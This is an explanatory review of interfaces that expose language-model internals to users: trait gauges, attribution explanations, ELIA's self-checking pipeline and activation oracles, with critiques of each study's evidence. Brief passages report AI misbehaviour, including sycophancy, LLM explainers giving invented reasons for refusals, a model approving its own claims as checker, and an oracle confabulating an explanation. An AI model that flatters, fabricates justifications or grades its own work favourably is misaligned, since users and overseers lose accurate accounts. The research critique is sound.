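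The dashboard sits beside the chat and shows the most likely category for each attribute with a percentage. Users can also pin an attribute, such as setting gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again. The software then shifts the activations in ten layers along a direction while the chatbot writes. Chen and colleagues took this direction from a second set of probes, which changed the replies more reliably than the probes used for the displayed readings. In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after Chen and colleagues set the user's status to low, it wrote that no direct flights were available.

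Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried a plain chat, a chat with the dashboard, and a chat with the dashboard and its controls. Chen and colleagues could check the dashboard's readings against participants' own knowledge of their age, gender and education. After six turns, the readings were right 78 per cent of the time on average, well below the figure for synthetic conversations. Across all turns, they were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women.

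These figures measure how well the readings matched the user, but an incorrect reading can still accurately reflect what the model had inferred about the user. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, which gave him a plausible reason for the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern several times.

Ten participants said their trust depended on whether the dashboard described them accurately. Others lost trust after using the controls. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and the chatbot shortened another participant's ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days when he set his status to low. The sample was small and highly educated, but these participants could base their trust on how well the readings matched their own lives and how the answers changed when they used the controls.

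Five participants described the chatbot's guesses about them as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Participants still strongly wanted to see the readings, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7. One said they would rather see and adjust the chatbot's model of them than have it stay invisible.

### A preview of a chatbot's personality

In Karny and colleagues' 2025 experiment, 80 people wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show each of eight traits, such as empathy, honesty and formality. Forty-two then saw a sunburst, a ring of wedges that shows the score for each trait and its opposite. Desirable traits were green, harmful ones red and neutral ones grey. The others saw only a list of definitions. Everyone could chat for ten minutes and revise the prompt.

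Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 trait labels that Karny and colleagues could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). The largest gap was for "serious", which they greatly underestimated. In an interview for MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn calls these misjudgements a blind spot in how people design personalised AI.

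The blind spot may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than "11 of 15" suggests. Participants' predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 labels, and the correlation for empathy was 0.68, so people seem to have had a fair idea of which prompts would make the chatbot more empathetic. Their predictions differed from the gauge's scores in size, which can happen because the rating scale and the gauge use different units or zero points. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made predictions look more extreme.

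The gauge was also less reliable for some traits than for others. Karny and colleagues tested it with system prompts written to express each trait at a set level from 1 to 5. Those levels explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the gauge's scores for five traits, but only about 56 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement and 34 per cent for hallucination. Four of the 11 misjudged labels ("encouraging", "honest", "sycophantic" and "factual") come from these three traits, so the gauge may have caused some of the error.

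After the chat, people who had seen the sunburst rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, and the others at 5.13. The difference was statistically significant, but the sunburst group had started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The study is therefore weak evidence that the sunburst raised trust.

The sunburst did not change how people revised their chatbots. Participants wrote 1.64 versions of the prompt on average with it and 1.58 without, and the finished chatbots had similar traits. People who saw it did not feel better able to predict unintended behaviour, but they still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. Pataranutaporn concludes in the interview that "transparency alone is not enough".

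Higher trust would be a good result if the chatbots deserved it or if people had learned to tell when they did. Karny and colleagues asked participants to predict the chatbot's traits only before they saw the sunburst chart, so the study can't show whether the chart made their judgements more accurate. If participants had overestimated honesty and underestimated flattery, an accurate chart should have made many of them more cautious. The chart gave one participant reason not to trust the chatbot. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw in the chart that the chatbot didn't prioritise them, and then received false information.

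Karny and colleagues suggest that people trusted the system more because they could see how their prompts affected it. That may be right, but a chart with random wedges might have had the same effect. Showing such a chart to a third group would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Following the traits turn by turn

A chart drawn from the system prompt goes out of date as the conversation continues, so Pataranutaporn's group built a second version that updates after every message. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested it with 246 people in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. The display runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and covers empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness. A related method, Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, tracks a single direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from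 other characters, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration of it. Karny and colleagues think one axis gives users too little information about which traits are changing.

The new display has three parts. The sunburst shows the current scores. Below it, a drift panel plots one trait as a line of dots, one for each turn. Clicking a dot brings back the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the corresponding message. Drift cues point out the largest change. If empathy changed most, the words "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" appear under the user's message, and the matching parts of the display pulse gently. Karny and colleagues added the cues because several traits change at once and users could easily miss an important shift.

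Participants completed two sessions, the first without a gauge. In the second, 81 people had no gauge, 85 had a static sunburst based on the system prompt, and 80 had the full dynamic display. In each session, participants read the chatbot's system prompt, rated the six traits from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. One session used a conventional assistant and the other a bold role-playing character, in an order that varied between participants.

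The main outcome was calibration error, the typical gap between a person's ratings and the activation scores:

calibration error = √[ ⅙ Σ (rating − score)² ]

The sum covers the six traits, with ratings divided by 10 so that both scales run from −1 to 1. For the ratings after the chat, Karny and colleagues mainly used each trait's average score over the whole conversation.

In the first session, the errors were about 0.6 to 0.7, or six to seven points on the 20-point scale. Talking to the chatbot didn't reduce them. For the assistant, the error was 0.57 before the chat and 0.64 after it, and for the role-playing character it was 0.63 before and 0.69 after.

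The table shows the main results from the second session. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between group averages in standard deviations, and a negative number means less error.

| Comparison | Ratings and scores compared | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Either display against none | Before the chat, with the starting scores | −0.49 |
| Either display against none | After the chat, with the average scores | −0.36 |
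| Either display against none | After the chat, with the final scores | −0.35 |
| Dynamic against static | After the chat, with the average scores | −0.32 |
| Dynamic against static | After the chat, with the final scores | not significant |

These effects are modest. If the errors follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.36 means that about 64 per cent of people with a display had a smaller error than the average person without one. The benefit came mainly in the role-playing sessions, where the chatbot was harder to predict.

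Over the study, people without a gauge also became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.27. Neither of the other groups showed an increase. Karny and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the displays temper overconfidence. A significant rise in one group and none in the others doesn't establish that the groups differed, but the interpretation is plausible, since seeing a gauge repeatedly differ from their expectations could make people more modest.

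People who saw the dynamic display reported checking it more often, and relying on it more when rating the chatbot, than people who saw the static one. They found it more innovative but less clear. On 15 October 2026, Neuronpedia announced Drift Calibrator, a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab that it lists as user-interface research.

### Marked against their own gauge

Karny and colleagues graded participants against the same activation scores that the displays showed, so seeing a display could improve participants' grades even if the scores were inaccurate. Similarly, if people guessed a room's temperature and were graded against a thermometer, those who could see the thermometer would do better even if it read five degrees too high.

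The problem is clearest in the ratings people gave before the chat. People with a display had the sunburst chart beside the rating form, and it showed the scores that counted as correct. The comparison of these ratings produced the largest effect, −0.49. Karny and colleagues treat it mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

They argue that the ratings after the chat are different, because participants had to judge the whole conversation and no single view of the display gave them that judgement. The final scores support this argument, since people with the dynamic display had no clear lead over the static group, which they should have had if they had simply copied the last sunburst.

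But people can combine many readings into one impression without learning anything from the chatbot's replies. The drift panel plots every score for a trait in one place, so a participant who ignored the replies and roughly averaged the dots would have done very well.

People can also learn the rating scale from a display. On the form, participants rated the "activation level" of each trait, and someone without a gauge can't know whether a kind reply counts as +3 or +9. If the wedges seldom go past halfway, people who see them will learn to give moderate ratings, and their error will fall even if they understand the chatbot no better than before.

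P224, a participant described by Karny and colleagues, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice about making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. P224 looked at the display but preferred to judge the text, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, although they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive on the surface. An outside reader might well agree with P224 that the chatbot was empathetic.

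Participant P146 saw the static sunburst chart, which showed mild empathy throughout, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The current score, which P146 could not see, had fallen to −0.65 after a question about retirement accounts and stayed low. P146's judgement, based on the text alone, matched the activations rather than the outdated chart. Karny and colleagues picked participants with unusually high or low errors, so the cases don't show how often judgements based on the text differ from the gauge.

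The empathy direction may partly separate factual talk from emotional talk, because the unempathetic prompts behind it told the model to focus only on facts. P146's empathy score fell when the subject changed to personal finance, and P229's averaged −0.46 in a conversation about politics and retirement savings. P229 watched the display closely, lowered the empathy rating to match and ended up among the best-calibrated people in the dynamic group. If the gauge does score factual answers as cold, P229 learned to reproduce that error. Researchers could test this by scoring warm and cold replies to the same factual questions.

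### What the validation covers

Karny and colleagues checked their scores before the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 system prompts for each trait, ten at each level from 1 to 10. For all six traits, a straight line relating the scores to these levels accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation (*R*² ≥ 0.90). Three people, including one of the authors, rated 60 of the 600 prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average. These results are good evidence that the scores respond to what a system prompt asks for, and a clear improvement on the results for the weaker traits in the first study.

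The human ratings don't show that the scores match the chatbot's replies, because the raters judged the prompts and not the replies. If a model is told to be toxic, its activations could reflect that instruction even if it refuses to follow it, so the gauge might show high toxicity above a harmless reply. Refusals did cause trouble when Karny and colleagues built the directions for toxicity and sycophancy, and they had to generate more replies and use a stronger judge.

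*R*² also doesn't measure whether the gauge has the right zero point or units. Adding 0.5 to every score, or doubling them all, would leave *R*² unchanged. Either change could greatly alter the calibration error, because that error is the gap between ratings and scores. So a high *R*² does not justify using the scores as the correct answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

Another check used simulated conversations, with user messages written to bring out each trait. Under the assistant prompt, the empathy messages raised the empathy score by 0.66, but the sycophancy messages raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The messages may have failed to make the chatbot flatter the user, or the gauge may have failed to detect the flattery. Ratings of the replies would have shown which. Sycophancy is one of the traits users most need to be warned about, since people tend to enjoy being agreed with.

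A direction may change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They fitted it to general questions, both with an empty prompt and with an instruction to give the opposite of the correct answer, so that it would not just track what the model was about to say. Then they replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they had been along the direction, but answers to questions related to the conversation switched sides. For example, the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) that started on the "true" side was on the "false" side by the end.

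Karny and colleagues built their directions from single replies and then used them throughout a conversation, so their trait gauge could have the same problem. The "honest" wedge could stay long even after the direction behind it had come to represent something else. This has not been shown for the six personality traits, because Lampinen and colleagues tested directions for factuality and ethics. They think the flips may occur because the model adopts a role that the conversation suggests. If so, the readings would be least reliable in role-play, where the displays seemed to help most. They also found that pushing activations along a fixed direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation, so controls like TalkTuner's may work inconsistently.

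### Ratings from people who never saw the gauge

Independent ratings of the chatbot's behaviour would address much of this. Several people who had seen neither the display nor the scores could read each transcript and rate the replies on the same six traits. Comparing their ratings with the activation scores turn by turn would show whether the gauge tracks behaviour, whether it becomes less accurate as a conversation goes on, and whether replies that score zero seem neutral to readers. Where the raters disagreed, nobody should expect participants to find a single correct answer.

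Researchers could then rescore the 246 participants against the independent ratings. If people with the dynamic display still came closest, they had probably learned something about the chatbot, but if their advantage disappeared, they had mainly learned to predict the gauge. Karny and colleagues have released their data and code, so this may not require a new experiment.

Karny and colleagues prefer activations to ratings of text because a model might put pleasing a user ahead of accuracy without any sign in its wording for raters to notice. But if such a tendency matters, it should affect the chatbot's behavior somewhere. To test for sycophancy, researchers could ask the same factual question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and see whether the answer changes. They could also hide the display and ask participants to predict the chatbot's reply to a new message. Another group could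 see readings from someone else's conversation. If their ratings followed these false readings, the display would be influencing them whether or not it was accurate.

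## Text written from a display and checked claim by claim

A trait gauge gives users one word and a level, while other tools write whole paragraphs about their displays. The text can come from a program that fills in fixed templates, a language model given the numerical scores, or a vision-language model that is also given an image of the display. Templates rarely misreport a score. People find language models' text easier to understand, but a language model may write a plausible explanation that the display doesn't support.

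### Filling in templates

Feldhus and colleagues built a template system for classifiers of film reviews and news articles. It searches the scores for important words and short phrases, then inserts them into sentences such as "The words …, … and … are most important". On an ordinary desktop processor, it wrote texts for 25,000 reviews in under two minutes.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) takes a similar approach to images to rule out invented details. Its software groups image regions by shape, adds up the scores for each kind of shape and names up to three kinds that supported the prediction. The text leaves out shapes that counted against the prediction, so it can be accurate but one-sided.

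Feldhus and colleagues measure how much a text leaves out with a quantity they call coverage:

coverage = (sum of |score| over the words mentioned) / (sum of |score| over all words)

In the earlier example, "not", "bad" and "at all" had occlusion scores of 0.75, 0.60 and −0.04. A text that mentions only "not" has a coverage of 0.75/1.39, or 54 per cent. One that mentions "not" and "bad" has 97 per cent coverage, although it omits "at all", the only piece that counted against the rating.

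### Giving a language model the scores

For their other system, Feldhus and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the input text with a score after each word, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31)", and asked it to explain the prediction briefly. GPT-3.5 mismatched words and scores more often when they were supplied as separate lists.

Ten people with a background in computational linguistics then read each text with one kind of explanation and guessed what the classifier had predicted. T5, a smaller language model, did the same task using only the written explanation.

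| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's correct guesses, film reviews | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| People's correct guesses, news | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Ease of understanding out of 7, film reviews | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Ease of understanding out of 7, news | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |
| T5's correct guesses, film reviews | | 94.3% | 81.3% |
| T5's correct guesses, news | | 91.9% | 69.2% |

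People found GPT-3.5's texts the easiest to understand on both tasks, but guessed better with them only on film reviews. T5 did much worse with GPT-3.5's texts than with templates. Part of that gap may come from testing on different reviews and news items. The GPT-3.5 percentages, unlike the template percentages, are consistent with a test on the human study's 80 reviews and 120 news items, which were chosen to include many of the classifier's mistakes.

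Some of GPT-3.5's errors were serious. It changed a reviewer's "good premise" to "bad premise", which reverses the evidence. It also confused negative scores with negative sentiment, and interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5 per cent of the film-review texts. But it questioned the prediction for 11 of the 20 reviews that the classifier got wrong. Users would probably welcome this, but it seems to have been based on the review itself, since attribution scores don't show whether a prediction is correct.

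### Plausible falsehoods

Much of the recent work turns scores for tabular data, such as a loan applicant's record, into written narratives. The scores usually come from SHAP, a widely used technique based on the Shapley method. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposed automated measures for these narratives. Later studies check the rank, value and sign that a narrative gives for each feature, which here means an entry in the record, such as income. The sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

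In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission, with 100 cases of each type. Every prompt included the three most important features with their SHAP scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the sign of the scores right 98.6 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 71.2 per cent.

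In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the explainer gave something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. Some entries in the credit data sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour, such as a "critical" credit history or having no checking account. GPT-4o-mini never described these correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. In a third of the student cases, all three top features pointed towards passing, so none of them justified assigning remedial classes. Two models from Mistral gave reasons anyway, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

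Errors like these can be more common for some groups. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in that range, and GPT-4o-mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no group differences in accuracy. However, when Claude knew the race of law school applicants, it added a disclaimer to the narratives for 38 per cent of non-white applicants and 12 per cent of white ones, stating that race and gender had played no role. The disclaimers counted towards a 250-word limit, so the narratives that contained them explained less.

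Better models help, but readers may not notice when they have a worse one. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes an intensive care study in which clinicians preferred written narratives even though the narratives contained unsupported statements.

### Adding the picture

A vision-language model can also misread the chart. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, found that some models got the coordinates of data points wrong and then gave wrong answers based on them. Answers improved substantially when the models were given the correct coordinates. Often the vision part of the model had represented the coordinates correctly, and the error arose when the information passed to the language part.

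Newer models make the same kind of mistake less often, but still make it. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), wrong numerical values were GPT-5.1's main weakness. *PlotPick* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 93.9 out of 100 for extracting numbers from six chart types and 71.8 for twelve other types.

A tool that drew the chart already has the numbers, so it makes sense to pass them to the explainer model. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which covers energy systems, gives the model only the numbers. Eidt and Feldhus's ELIA sends both the heatmap and a summary of the largest scores. The heatmap may help the model refer to things the user can see, such as bright areas. Eidt and Feldhus don't compare this with a summary-only version, so it's hard to know whether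 the heatmap improves the text or just adds something to misread.

### "The capital of France is" on three pages

Eidt and Feldhus follow one prompt, "The capital of France is", through all three of ELIA's analysis pages. OLMo-2 is again the model being analyzed, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B generates the explanations.

The attribution page offers gradient saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion. For this prompt, "France" gets the highest saliency score. The page also has an "influence tracer", which retrieves documents from OLMo's training data that resemble the prompt. The name is misleading, because a document can resemble a prompt without influencing the answer.

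The second page compares the prompt with *function vectors*, which are average activations for different kinds of task. Eidt and Feldhus wrote example prompts for 120 categories, five for each, and averaged the final-layer activations at the last token within each category. For a new prompt with activation *a* and a category average *v*, the page computes the cosine similarity:

similarity = *a*·*v* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*v*‖)

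Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A three-dimensional scatter plot, a bar chart and a sunburst display the results. The France prompt appears among "Abstractive Tasks" and scores highly on "Next Item" and "Country Capitals".

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "The capital of France is" is itself one of the example prompts for the country-capital category, so the page is partly comparing the prompt with itself. Even if the five activations in a category had nothing in common, with equal lengths and all at right angles to one another, each would have a similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, to their average. A capital city that wasn't in the examples would have made a better demonstration.

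The third page shows an attribution graph built from a transcoder with 512 features per layer. Qwen labels each feature from the tokens that activate it most. For the France prompt, the early layers have features for "article usage" and "country-related information", the middle layers for "country-related terms", and the late layers for "Geographical knowledge" and "country-related phrases". Eidt and Feldhus interpret this as the model building up from basic grammar to sophisticated geographical knowledge. The labels barely support that, since country features appear at every stage. In a longer explanation in their appendix, also for a prompt about a country's capital, a "country capitals" feature is active as early as layer 4, and "article structures" are still prominent in layer 21.

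### How ELIA checks its text

After writing an explanation, ELIA checks it in three steps:

1. Qwen rereads its own text and lists every factual claim that could be verified.
2. Ordinary code compares numerical claims, such as which layer had the highest activation, with the stored data.
3. For more abstract claims, such as "Early layers handle syntax", Qwen acts as a fact-checker and judges whether the claim is plausible given the data.

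Users see each claim marked as verified or contradicted, along with the evidence. The table gives the results for each kind of text.

| Page | What the text explains | Claims verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Gradient saliency | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| | Integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| | Occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |
| Function vectors | Position in the scatter plot | 23 of 24 | 95.8% |
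| | Function types | 47 of 47 | 100.0% |
| | Categories | 44 of 48 | 91.7% |
| | Changes across layers | 36 of 36 | 100.0% |
| Circuits | Whole graph | 45 of 46 | 97.8% |
| | Part of the graph | 132 of 137 | 96.4% |
| | Single features | 120 of 125 | 96.0% |

Altogether, 628 of 667 claims (94 per cent) passed. The 39 failures show that the checker doesn't approve everything. Eidt and Feldhus describe the circuit scores as "uniformly perfect" in their text, but their table lists them as 96 to 98 per cent.

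However, a reader sees a whole explanation, and one wrong claim can spoil it. On the attribution page, 181 of 204 claims passed. If claims pass independently at that rate, an explanation with seven claims, like one in the appendix, would have all seven pass about 43 per cent of the time.

### What gets through

The appendix gives the checker's verdicts on three explanations, one from each page. Several approvals on the attribution and circuit pages are doubtful.

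In the attribution example, the highest-scoring tokens are a full stop, "of" and "The", not "France". Qwen explained that "of" was influential, "especially in connecting the phrase 'capital' to 'France'", and that this ensured the correct answer, "Paris". The checker marked the whole claim as verified because the average score for "of" was 0.15, above the threshold of 0.08. That score supports the claim that "of" had some influence, but gives no evidence that it connected the other two words or secured the answer. To find out, someone would have to replace "of", run OLMo again and see whether "Paris" became less likely.

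Another claim in the same explanation was that these tokens are pivotal. Qwen accepted it on the grounds that such tokens contribute to grammatical structure, which is true of English but is little evidence about OLMo.

The circuit example relies even more on general assumptions about language models. Qwen approved its own statement that the early layers break down the basic elements of the input, on the grounds that it is a "well-established general principle" that early layers handle syntax and basic patterns. That may be a fair generalisation, but a checker that relies on it would approve the claim for any prompt. It is also unlikely to flag features on screen that don't fit, such as the early "country capitals" feature and the late "article structures" feature.

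Qwen also wrote that high activations in the last layers suggested strong confidence in the output. The checker agreed on the grounds that late layers combine information to produce the output. The software could have determined OLMo's confidence by looking up the probability it gave to "Paris".

Even the exact matches on this page are weaker evidence than they seem. When the text mentions "country-related terms" in layer 10, the checker finds a feature there labeled "Identifying country-related terms" and approves the claim. But Qwen wrote both the text and the label, so the match shows only that Qwen copied the label correctly.

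Eidt and Feldhus anticipated the objection that Qwen checks its own work. They reply that the checker relies heavily on comparisons with data, and that when Qwen has to judge a claim, hard-coded rules and fixed lists of synonyms limit what it can approve. They also run it at temperature zero with a fixed seed. These safeguards answer the objection well for numerical claims. For other claims, the fixed settings make a verdict repeatable but not more accurate, and the rules did not catch the examples above. Language models also tend to favour their own outputs when they act as judges, a bias reviewed in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Nobody has measured how much this affects ELIA, but having a different model judge the same claims would be a simple test.

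The interventions on OLMo offer firmer evidence. Disabling the parts that the circuit page had picked out changed the output more than disabling random ones. This does test the graph, but the test may be an easy one, because most features are inactive on any given prompt and disabling an inactive feature changes nothing. Random features that were equally active would make a tougher comparison. The result also doesn't show whether the labels are right or whether the paragraph beside the graph describes those features correctly.

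### Narrower claims and a separate reader

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), the language model does less of the checking. It extracts the rank, sign and value given for each feature in a narrative, and a simple rule compares them with the SHAP table. The system then passes the list of features with errors to the writer model, which revises the narrative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and extractor, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two.

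Claude can't get a wrong sign past this check by arguing for it, because the rule makes the comparison. Claude could still misread the narrative, and He and Martens found that every model they tried sometimes reported errors in narratives that had none. Having all five models vote on the extraction improved the results for four of the five models they tested. A writer can also pass the check by being vague, since a narrative with "often" in place of a number counts as correct on value. When He and Martens added another agent to improve the prose's flow, rank accuracy dropped on four of the five datasets.

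Van den Bulck and colleagues used an extractor from a company that had produced none of the narratives, and they did not give it the correct answers. They checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

These checks work because someone decided in advance what a claim would look like. ELIA's explanations are freer in form, so its check depends heavily on how Qwen divides them into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that an extracted claim follow from the original text and keep its meaning when it stands alone. It doesn't require claims to be small, but size seems to matter here. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that verifiers tended to accept compound claims on partial evidence, as happened with the sentence about "of". Splitting that sentence would have given one claim that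 the data support and two that they can't test. ELIA would then need a third verdict, "not testable with these data", besides verified and contradicted.

The same technique can check a reader's interpretation of a chart. In *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* by Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), users type what they think a SHAP chart shows. GPT-4o turns the sentence into a structured claim, and the software highlights the relevant part of the chart or draws a more suitable one. One user thought that blood pressure raised the predicted progression of diabetes in most patients, but a second chart showed that it didn't. In a trial with 25 people, those who had missed an error in a statement caught it 56 per cent of the time after seeing the new charts. The trial was small and had no comparison group that just looked at the original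 chart again.

### Eighteen students

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 undergraduate computer science students, mostly beginners or intermediate users of language models. Each spent about an hour with all three pages, rated them and answered three multiple-choice questions per page.

The students rated the attribution page significantly lower than the other two pages, and its heatmap had the lowest median for ease of use, 3 out of 5. The scatter plot of function vectors had a median of 5 for clarity. In interviews, students praised the tool as a way to explore small parts of the circuit graph but often found the full graph overwhelming.

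Novices averaged 0.95 on the questions, intermediates 0.98 and experts 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (ρ = 0.30, *p* = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus suggest that ELIA reduced the barriers for people with little experience. They put it more strongly in the abstract in the published proceedings, where they write that the system "effectively leveled the playing field".

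The scores can't support this. Novices and experts differed by less than half a question out of nine, and the experts could not have scored higher. Easy questions would produce the same pattern whatever the students were looking at. The correlation is also very imprecise with 18 people. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have mattered a good deal.

More importantly, no group saw the displays without the written explanations, so the study can't show what the text contributed. The students might have answered from the displays, from what they already knew about computing, or with help from the facilitator, whom they often asked for context. The questions also didn't test whether students could tell a correct explanation from a wrong one.

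*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison, but used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. The two models estimated the error in a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use. They always received the data and the SHAP scores, with either no explanation, an explanation of that forecast, or one written for a different week.

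| Text shown | Correct estimates | Average confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| An explanation of another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Confidence rose with the right explanation, and nearly as much with the wrong one. In another test, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the input data so that the forecasts became unreliable. The models detected the problem in 30 per cent of cases without a written explanation and 15 per cent with one, perhaps because the text made strange inputs sound normal.

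People may well react differently, and one household's electricity bill is a narrow test. But the design would be quite easy to apply to ELIA. Some students would get only the displays, others the correct text, and others the text from another prompt. The questions would be hard enough that some students get them wrong.

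## Text generated directly from activations

ELIA's written explanations describe attribution scores, a comparison with other prompts or a graph. Several newer methods instead give an activation directly to a language model, which describes what the activation seems to contain. Users can read plain sentences instead of interpreting a chart, but this leaves them without a chart to check the sentences against.

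### Asking a model what an activation contains

Every layer of a transformer works on lists of numbers of the same length, so software can insert an activation where the numbers for a word would normally go. *Patchscopes* (2024) turned this into a general framework. The software inserts an activation from one prompt into a second prompt, whose wording leads the model to describe it. For example, it could insert the activation at "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower at "X" in "X is in the city of". This is the same operation as activation patching, but the second prompt is written only to get a description. The logit lens is a special case of the framework.

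Ordinary language models are not trained to answer questions about activations, so *LatentQA* trains one on activations paired with questions and answers. Researchers can supply the answers because they know the instructions given to the model that produced the activations. For example, if the instructions call for a formal tone, the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" is "formal".

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the model predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The resulting activation oracles can find information that isn't in the prompt. In one test, the subject model plays the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier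 method of reading the model's internals.

An oracle answers only the questions it is asked, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by about 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

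### A round trip through English

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the subject model, a verbaliser that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that tries to recover the activation from the text:

1. The subject model reads a passage, and the software records the activation *h* at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through.
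2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a few short snippets, *z*.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads *z* without seeing *h*. The software takes its activation at the last token and applies a learned adjustment to get an estimate, *ĥ*.
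4. The software measures how far *ĥ* is from *h*.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned *h̄* for every text would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

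Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) from a story about a dog and (0, 1) from a bread recipe. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. The reconstructor maps the verbaliser's text for the story to (0.8, 0.6) and its text for the recipe to (0, 1). The squared errors are 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 and 0, so *L* is 0.20 and the FVE is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60.

This score does not require the text to be true. If the verbaliser always called the story a recipe and the recipe a story, the reconstructor could learn the swap, and the FVE would still be 0.60.

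Training begins with a warm start, because an unmodified copy of the subject model writes nonsense when an activation replaces a word. Claude Opus 4.5 reads truncated passages and writes summaries listing the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

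The two models then train together on new activations without summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that the reconstructor can use. Its objective, as the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* explains, has two terms:

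reward = −log ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² − *β* × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbaliser's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and *β* sets the weight of this penalty. The first term would reward gibberish that helped the reconstructor, but the second would penalise it heavily because the warm-started verbaliser would almost never have written it. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose.

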